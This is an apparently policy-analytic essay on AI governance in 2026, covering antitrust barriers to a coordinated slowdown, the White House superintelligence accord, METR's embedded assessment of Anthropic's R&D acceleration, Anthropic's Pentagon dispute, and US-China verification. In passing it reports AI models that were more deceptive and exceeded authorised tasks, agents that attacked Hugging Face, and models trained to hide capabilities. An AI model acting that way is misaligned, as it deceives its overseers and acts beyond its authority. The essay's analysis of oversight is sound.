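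### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together face a legal difficulty. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to release better models more slowly could look like such a restriction. A company may slow down alone, and several may do so at once if each decides independently. Slowing down alone is the safest course legally, but it also puts the company at the greatest commercial disadvantage.

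Researchers had seen the problem coming. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work whenever a model failed. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause related work too. All would resume only after they had analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place. The paper describes four ways to organise this:

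- public pressure on developers who make no formal promise
- an agreement among developers
- a shared auditor whose findings would trigger a pause by all of its clients
- a legal requirement to test and pause

The agreement and the shared auditor carry the most antitrust risk, because competitors would be agreeing among themselves to pause. A legal requirement avoids that risk, but a legislature would have to pass it.

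On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their claim that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements are not in themselves an agreement, so the plaintiffs have to show that the companies did more than make them. But even a weak case can make lawyers wary of letting rivals meet.

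Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow companies to discuss safety. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption meant for safety agreements could just as easily protect agreements to keep prices high. Altman was right that much safety work needs no waiver, since a company can test its own models and give evaluators access without coordinating with competitors. A shared limit on the pace of AI development is different, because each company's willingness to accept it depends on what the others accept.

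### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, including checks that they do not hack other systems
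- an internal team to make sure that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them

The signatories called the Accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) emphasises that it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no prescribed testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and a company that wanted an easy assessment could look for a lenient one.

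The Accord improves on the Seoul commitments by making outside auditors and board members responsible for checking each company's controls. But it is weaker on when to stop, because companies promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep within limits, whereas none of the Accord's four layers includes a threshold for stopping or any limit on speed. The lack of such limits probably explains how Huang and Trump, who had both rejected a slowdown, could sign it alongside Amodei.

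### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic carried out the first step of Amodei's plan on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff would have access like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The comparison with banks overstates the oversight of the companies, since bank examiners work for regulators that can impose penalties.

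METR had already used such access in a separate project. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They examined test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on computing power, staffing and AI use, and conducted about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

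METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main statistical evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. If the score had been rising by 10 points a year, an estimate of 1.9 would mean that it was now rising by 19. The estimates vary widely:

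| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it leaves out uncertainty about which models to include, and that choice changes the result considerably. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. Anthropic's relatively slow period before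 late 2025 may also make the later rise look larger. The finding concerns well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and models could be improving more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it by October. Staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but Brinsa explains that this doesn't measure the company's progress. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for each to run, and all ten may fail.

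The finding does not show that Amodei broke his word. METR measured a year that was nearly over when he published his essay, and he had named the acceleration as his first reason for alarm. He had promised only to admit evaluators, not to slow down alone. Still, of three unreleased models that METR identified, one finished training in September or October. Anthropic was thus warning that the pace was dangerous while still training at that pace. A company that wanted mutual restraint but distrusted its rivals would behave this way, and so would one that never intended to slow down. Only Anthropic's behaviour after its rivals had accepted a limit could show which kind of company it is.

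METR's work gives stronger evidence about whether outsiders can rely on companies' own reports. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up research by a factor of less than 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

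Even a clearly written threshold in a safety policy restrains a company less if the company decides when it has reached it. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. After reading the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that a threshold in the policy for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already, in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

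Readers cannot check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, but it said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and both come from competition. Anthropic most wants to hide how its research works from the rivals who most need to know whether it is slowing down.

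### The November proposals

Later in November Amodei published a second essay suggesting that Congress build a law around five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and pacing. A law would deal with the antitrust problem and bind companies that had never volunteered. Amodei still considered stopping development infeasible and undesirable, but added in brackets that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This resembles the old promise to pause, but it depends on what the company believes, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to safeguards that outsiders could look for.

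In a roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic said that policies on releasing dangerous models might also need to cover the speed of research, and it plans to publish a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Anthropic could do this alone, and it gives up the sales that a new model would bring. But a company can suspend releases while it continues to train models and use them internally. METR had found that unreleased models were behind much of the acceleration, so a pause in releases protects the public from misuse without necessarily slowing the process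 that worried Amodei most. The pause began only three weeks after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, when having nothing newer to sell still cost the company fairly little.

### Restraint that cost something

Two other companies gave up an advantage in autumn 2026 without any promise that their rivals would do the same.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then Anthropic had released a new model, and the research group Epoch AI rated the two roughly equal.

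This is one of the rare cases in which outsiders can see the option that a company turned down. The delay gave rivals several weeks, which matters in a market where the best model changes often. But both principle and self-interest favored waiting, because customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could have harmed OpenAI far more than a late release. The case shows that competition does not always reward speed, though it is not evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous to others but reliable for its customers.

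The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

Removing the material from training was a sensible choice for Moonshot because it published the model's weights on 4 November. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out filters added afterwards, but teaching it something it never learned is harder. Moonshot appears to have lost little commercially, and in early December the model led all other downloadable models on one independent index. Moonshot reported the hacking figures itself, but they are more useful than most companies' accounts of their own restraint because they quantify what the company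 gave up. They also count against the common assumption in Washington that Chinese developers will never hold back unless forced to.

### Whose interests the pledges serve

Sceptics doubt the companies' motives, and the timing gives them reason to. Anthropic published its call to slow down while preparing to sell shares, and raised about $81 billion on 19 November. Warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to threaten the internet also advertises it. METR's finding of rapid progress, published two weeks before the sale, might have both worried the public and attracted investors.

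The companies can reply that a slowdown would reduce the growth that investors were paying for. ABC News reported that OpenAI had decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, though companies may delay share sales for several reasons. McCandlish said that Anthropic had begun arranging METR's study earlier in the year, before the September essay. This evidence doesn't establish what the leaders wanted, but it suggests that the share sale alone is a poor explanation, because Anthropic announced its pause in releases after it had the money.

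A second charge is that the largest companies are writing rules that suit themselves. Outside auditors, internal monitoring teams and independent board committees cost a large company a small share of its revenue but might cost a new one a great deal. Leaders of established companies also helped draft the Accord's approach and will meet to write its standards. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which his critics could quote as evidence.

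Amodei answers that the risks are real and that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years. His proposals also apply to companies at the frontier, so a start-up that builds products with someone else's model would avoid most of the burden. The charge is stronger against the auditing rules than against a limit on speed, because auditing raises costs for any newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier. A cap on the most capable models would instead hold back the leaders first and give slower companies time to catch up.

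## Company limits on military use

A company that limits military use of its AI can lose the contract to a rival with fewer restrictions. Unlike an ordinary buyer, a government can also ban the company's products or force it to supply them. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both measures in February 2026, about six weeks after Hegseth had told his department that it was in a race.

### Google's pledge and OpenAI's ban

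In 2017 Google began helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, other technology mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance technology that violated international norms. Google still offered to work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

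The pledge had a price. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. (It also lacked some of the required security certifications.)

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security. Google promises human oversight and respect for international law in the new principles, but it doesn't rule out any particular product.

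This supports the first view, though the rival that worried Google may not have been China. In late 2024 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced new defence work, so Google also risked losing American customers to American companies. Its employees also had less influence by then than in 2018, when the company gave way to protesters. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

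OpenAI's policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until January 2024, when it dropped the ban on military use but still told customers not to use its tools to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work it approved of, such as making software more secure, and did not cite a competitor. By the end of the year it was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

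### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Anthropic sold to the armed forces but prohibited particular uses. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a return to the tensions of Project Maven. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts, drawing on both sides' emails.

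American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

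That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". Better models could remove the objection about reliability but would strengthen the one about surveillance.

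On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

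The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract wording.

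### The government's case

Officials argued mainly that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. But the court said the record contained no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits themselves.

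A second argument was about trust. In the four-page memorandum behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later stopped defending that claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

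The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who could prevent the excluded uses in the future than about whether the armed forces should adopt them.

The influence of the race with China is hard to judge. Hegseth's January strategy, which described a race, also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, but the Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic months earlier. The passages the court quotes from Michael's memorandum concern the company's conduct, especially its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", not a foreign competitor. War may have mattered more. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, citing the danger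 of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in San Francisco on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explain how the laws differ:

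| | San Francisco, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Court blocked the designation and the wider bans | Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

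The appeals court ruled under the second law and did not reject Lin's reading of the first. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question under the second law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but he held that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would "manipulate" the model in a way that interfered with military work.

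Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" and concluded that it meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

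The judges also disagreed about motive. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had put up with years of Anthropic's public campaigning on AI safety and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin pointed to Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance", the timing, and Michael's friendly email after the designation. Both could be partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, which Lin stressed it was free to choose, but not why Hegseth tried to stop companies from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to the military.

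On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the same panel or by the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reached every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of broad legal importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the Pentagon's ban stood while the wider one remained blocked.

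On 20 November, Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and may be ones that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

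On the day Hegseth denounced Anthropic, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* describes the agreement as perplexing, because the first two red lines seemed the same as the demands that had ended Anthropic's deal.

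The contract wording that OpenAI published is weaker than the company's summary of it. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause could allow some weapons that Anthropic's ban would have excluded. OpenAI says later changes to law or policy would not loosen the contract, but the published wording specifies a dated version only for the weapons directive.

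OpenAI's limit on surveillance is firmer. On 2 March it published added wording that prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This answers part of Amodei's objection that the law has gaps. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still permit surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

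The companies also differed in how they could enforce their limits. Anthropic relied on a promise in a contract and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI keeps its models on cloud servers, runs its own filters and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. It argues that this arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. But a model on a server could choose the target for a weapon with a data link. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof that any of these protections worked.

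Google has been less open. In April 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". The reported text said that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful government decisions. If the report is accurate, the agreement includes some limits that Google has little power to enforce.

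| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal use prohibited | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | Not without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance prohibited | Intentional surveillance prohibited | Not without appropriate human oversight |
| Means of enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud servers, filters and staff | No veto over lawful decisions |

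Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Google kept Anthropic's limits, because all three companies name the same dangers. But Anthropic asked the Pentagon to give up uses that might be lawful, while OpenAI and Google mostly asked it to follow rules it already had. In an internal post after OpenAI's announcement, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". He later apologised for the post, which had leaked to the press.

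### When a refusal changes the outcome

If a rival will supply the same thing without the limit, one company's refusal changes who gets paid but not what the customer can do. If, for example, each rival independently had a 70% chance of refusing too, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about 34% with three rivals (0.7³) and about 12% with six. A refusal is therefore most effective when few companies can do the work.

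The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Palantir became the project's main contractor. A substitute for Anthropic was available within hours. But replacing a supplier takes time, and the Pentagon still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for war activities.

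The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model for finding software flaws that was harder to replace. Selected users got access in April, and news reports soon named the NSA and NASA among the agencies using it. Some participants in the pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). In December Anthropic offered a newer version to approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector. This shows that a scarce product gives its supplier bargaining power, but not that the Pentagon would have accepted the two limits to get Mythos, since defensive cybersecurity involves neither.

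A refusal can also matter if it changes the terms for everyone. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all AI companies and tightened its surveillance clause within days of Anthropic's public stand. The timing suggests that the controversy contributed to the tighter clause, though OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles clearer. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

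The punishment could have the opposite effect. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and trade associations told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment. Anthropic's losses may have been modest, partly because Lin blocked the measures in March. The appeals court noted that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the ban. But another company could not count on a quick injunction or on growing as Anthropic did, and the appeals ruling makes the threat more credible.

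If every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would have to accept it or go without. This resembles an assurance game, because each company could refuse more safely if it expected the others to refuse too. But a joint refusal could raise the same antitrust problems as a joint slowdown. The government could also invoke the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do, so even a united industry could not be sure of keeping its limit.

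Anthropic had reasons to refuse that did not depend on the outcome. It told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Someone who believes a use is wrong may decline to take part even if others will. By that standard, Anthropic's principle survived, because the company kept its two limits even though it expected this to be very expensive. Few AI principles have survived in this demanding sense. But the limits now restrain the Pentagon very little, because it has mostly stopped using Claude for military work.

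### Who should set the limits

The democratic case for leaving these decisions to the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. An army that bought models from five suppliers might also have to follow five sets of moral rules, and the next company to impose rules might have worse motives than Anthropic's. A supplier with large sales in China, for example, might forbid the use of its models to defend Taiwan. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business. In his view, Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

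Anthropic agrees that military decisions belong to the armed forces, and says it objected only to two broad categories of use. Its defenders can add that the company knows better than its customer where its product fails. They can compare it to an aircraft maker, which can certify a plane only up to a certain speed without taking command of the air force. This comparison suits autonomous weapons, where Amodei's objection was about reliability, better than surveillance, where he objected partly to what an accurate system could do.

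Limiting military use to what is "lawful" also gives elected government less say than it seems to. American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive most of its own policies on them. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore leaves many decisions to the officials who want the technology, not to Congress. Those officials do not always agree. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

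Supporters also argue that the limits help America compete. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials backed a rehearing. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported the claim that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. A government that punishes its best suppliers may get worse technology, so even officials who care only about winning have a reason to tolerate some refusals.

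The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against one that states its terms in advance and offers to help the customer move to another supplier, as Amodei repeatedly did. Congress has a better claim than either the company or the Pentagon to set the limits. A statute that bound the Pentagon itself would also solve the problem of substitution, because no American company could win a contract by dropping a limit. But Congress would have to pass it over the objections of a department that thinks such limits could make it lose the race.

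## What the United States and China could agree and check

A U.S. statute could bind the Pentagon and every American company, but not China. To answer the objection that limits would make the United States lose the race, the two countries would need rules that both accept and that each can check the other is following. So far they have made a few general statements about AI, and there is no publicly known arrangement for checking whether either country abides by them.

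### From Lima to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the clearest of these statements in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reuters reported that each government included the point in its own account of the meeting. They did not sign a treaty or define what control meant. Their officials had opened a dialogue on AI in Geneva that May, but did not hold a second round under Biden.

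Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in September 2026. Afterwards the American government announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called a hotline. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November.

| Meeting | In a government's own account | Only in American officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (both governments) | – |
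| State visit, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel (United States) | – |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI "always under human control" (China) | "Joint guardrails" are necessary (Trump); humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent) |

Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described. Read strictly, that agreement would go further than the Pentagon's directive, which does not require a person to approve each attack. A real agreement of that kind should therefore lead to new orders for American forces, and none have appeared. The Chinese phrase is close to what Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025, so using it was hardly a concession.

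The incident channel is more modest but more practical. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company while pursuing another task, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The US government could tell the Chinese government within minutes that it had not ordered an attack. Chinese officials might not believe it, but neither side gives up any military advantage by talking, so the channel can work without inspectors.

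### How the two governments answered the call to slow down

Neither government welcomed Amodei's September proposal to pace frontier AI. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reports that Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins". The same article quotes the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, without saying where or when he used it. The Global Times often takes a harder line than Chinese diplomats, so its reaction is only a rough guide to what Beijing would accept.

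The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would then accept limits on its AI from a country that still denied it the best chips.

The form of the limit would matter a great deal to both sides. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best American models score 180, the best Chinese models score 165, and each side gains 15 points a year. If both slow to 5 points a year, the United States stays 15 points ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. If both instead keep their current pace but accept a ceiling of 185, American companies reach it in four months and Chinese companies in sixteen, and the lead disappears. China therefore has a reason to prefer a ceiling, while the United States has a reason to prefer a limit on speed. A ceiling would also give the side that is behind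 more reason to join, which matters because that side is harder to persuade in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

Opponents of a pause can also point to Chinese ambitions. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. Shortly after the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, Wu announced a roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion of investment. This weakens the claim that nobody in China is pursuing superintelligence, although the plan is one company's rather than the government's.

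Leaders' public statements are poor evidence of whether they would accept a reliable mutual limit, because a president who would accept one still has a reason to sound uninterested before negotiations begin. Even if both governments were willing, neither could be sure that the other was complying.

### Why proof can endanger the side that gives it

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring itself often prevents an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre quote their central point, that the transparency that proves one side's compliance may also reveal weaknesses the other can exploit. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learns the base's layout and defenses. In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq's government feared after the 1991 Gulf War that inspections would make an American attack easier.

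Let *c* be the least access that would reliably catch a cheat, and *s* the most access a country can allow without putting itself in danger. An agreement is possible only if

*c* ≤ *s*

If inspectors need to see 60% of a site to catch cheating (*c*), and the host is in danger once they have seen 40% (*s*), no amount of inspection satisfies both sides, however much goodwill they have. Better instruments can solve this by lowering *c* to 30%, and better defences can solve it by raising *s* to 70%.

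AI is a hard case on both counts. *c* is high because a forbidden model runs on the same chips as a permitted one, so inspectors learn little from counting equipment. *s* is low because, unlike someone counting missiles, an inspector who reads a company's training code may leave able to copy the improvement that put it ahead. Inspecting military software also carries the usual risk of exposing weaknesses, since anyone who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

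### Chips, data centres and training runs

Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to see, because a large data centre needs buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, all of which satellites can pick up. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the American and Soviet governments relied on their own intelligence to check the SALT I treaty, so a limit on the largest sites might not need inspectors. A few countries also control essential steps in making advanced chips, which makes it possible to estimate how many of these chips exist.

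But satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. The same chips can run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. The steps in chip-making also may not stay so concentrated. Lamberth and Scharre warn that American export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to find other suppliers, and give toolmakers a reason to design American parts out of their machines. Controls imposed by one side may therefore weaken the bottleneck that a later agreement would depend on.

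To check training itself, inspectors would need records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep enough information about every training run to show how it had produced those snapshots. Governments would track chips from the factory so that inspectors knew which ones to examine.

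Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a government secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips held evidence of it, a random check of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The method fails if the government uses chips it never declared or alters the software that takes the snapshots. It would also be hard to add to the many chips companies already own.

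### Released models and weapons

Governments can check released models without anybody's permission. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American researchers can download and test the models. Chinese researchers can learn a good deal about American models by using them, even though the weights are secret. A rule against companies releasing models that can help make a biological weapon would therefore be fairly easy to police, unless a developer had trained its model to hide the ability.

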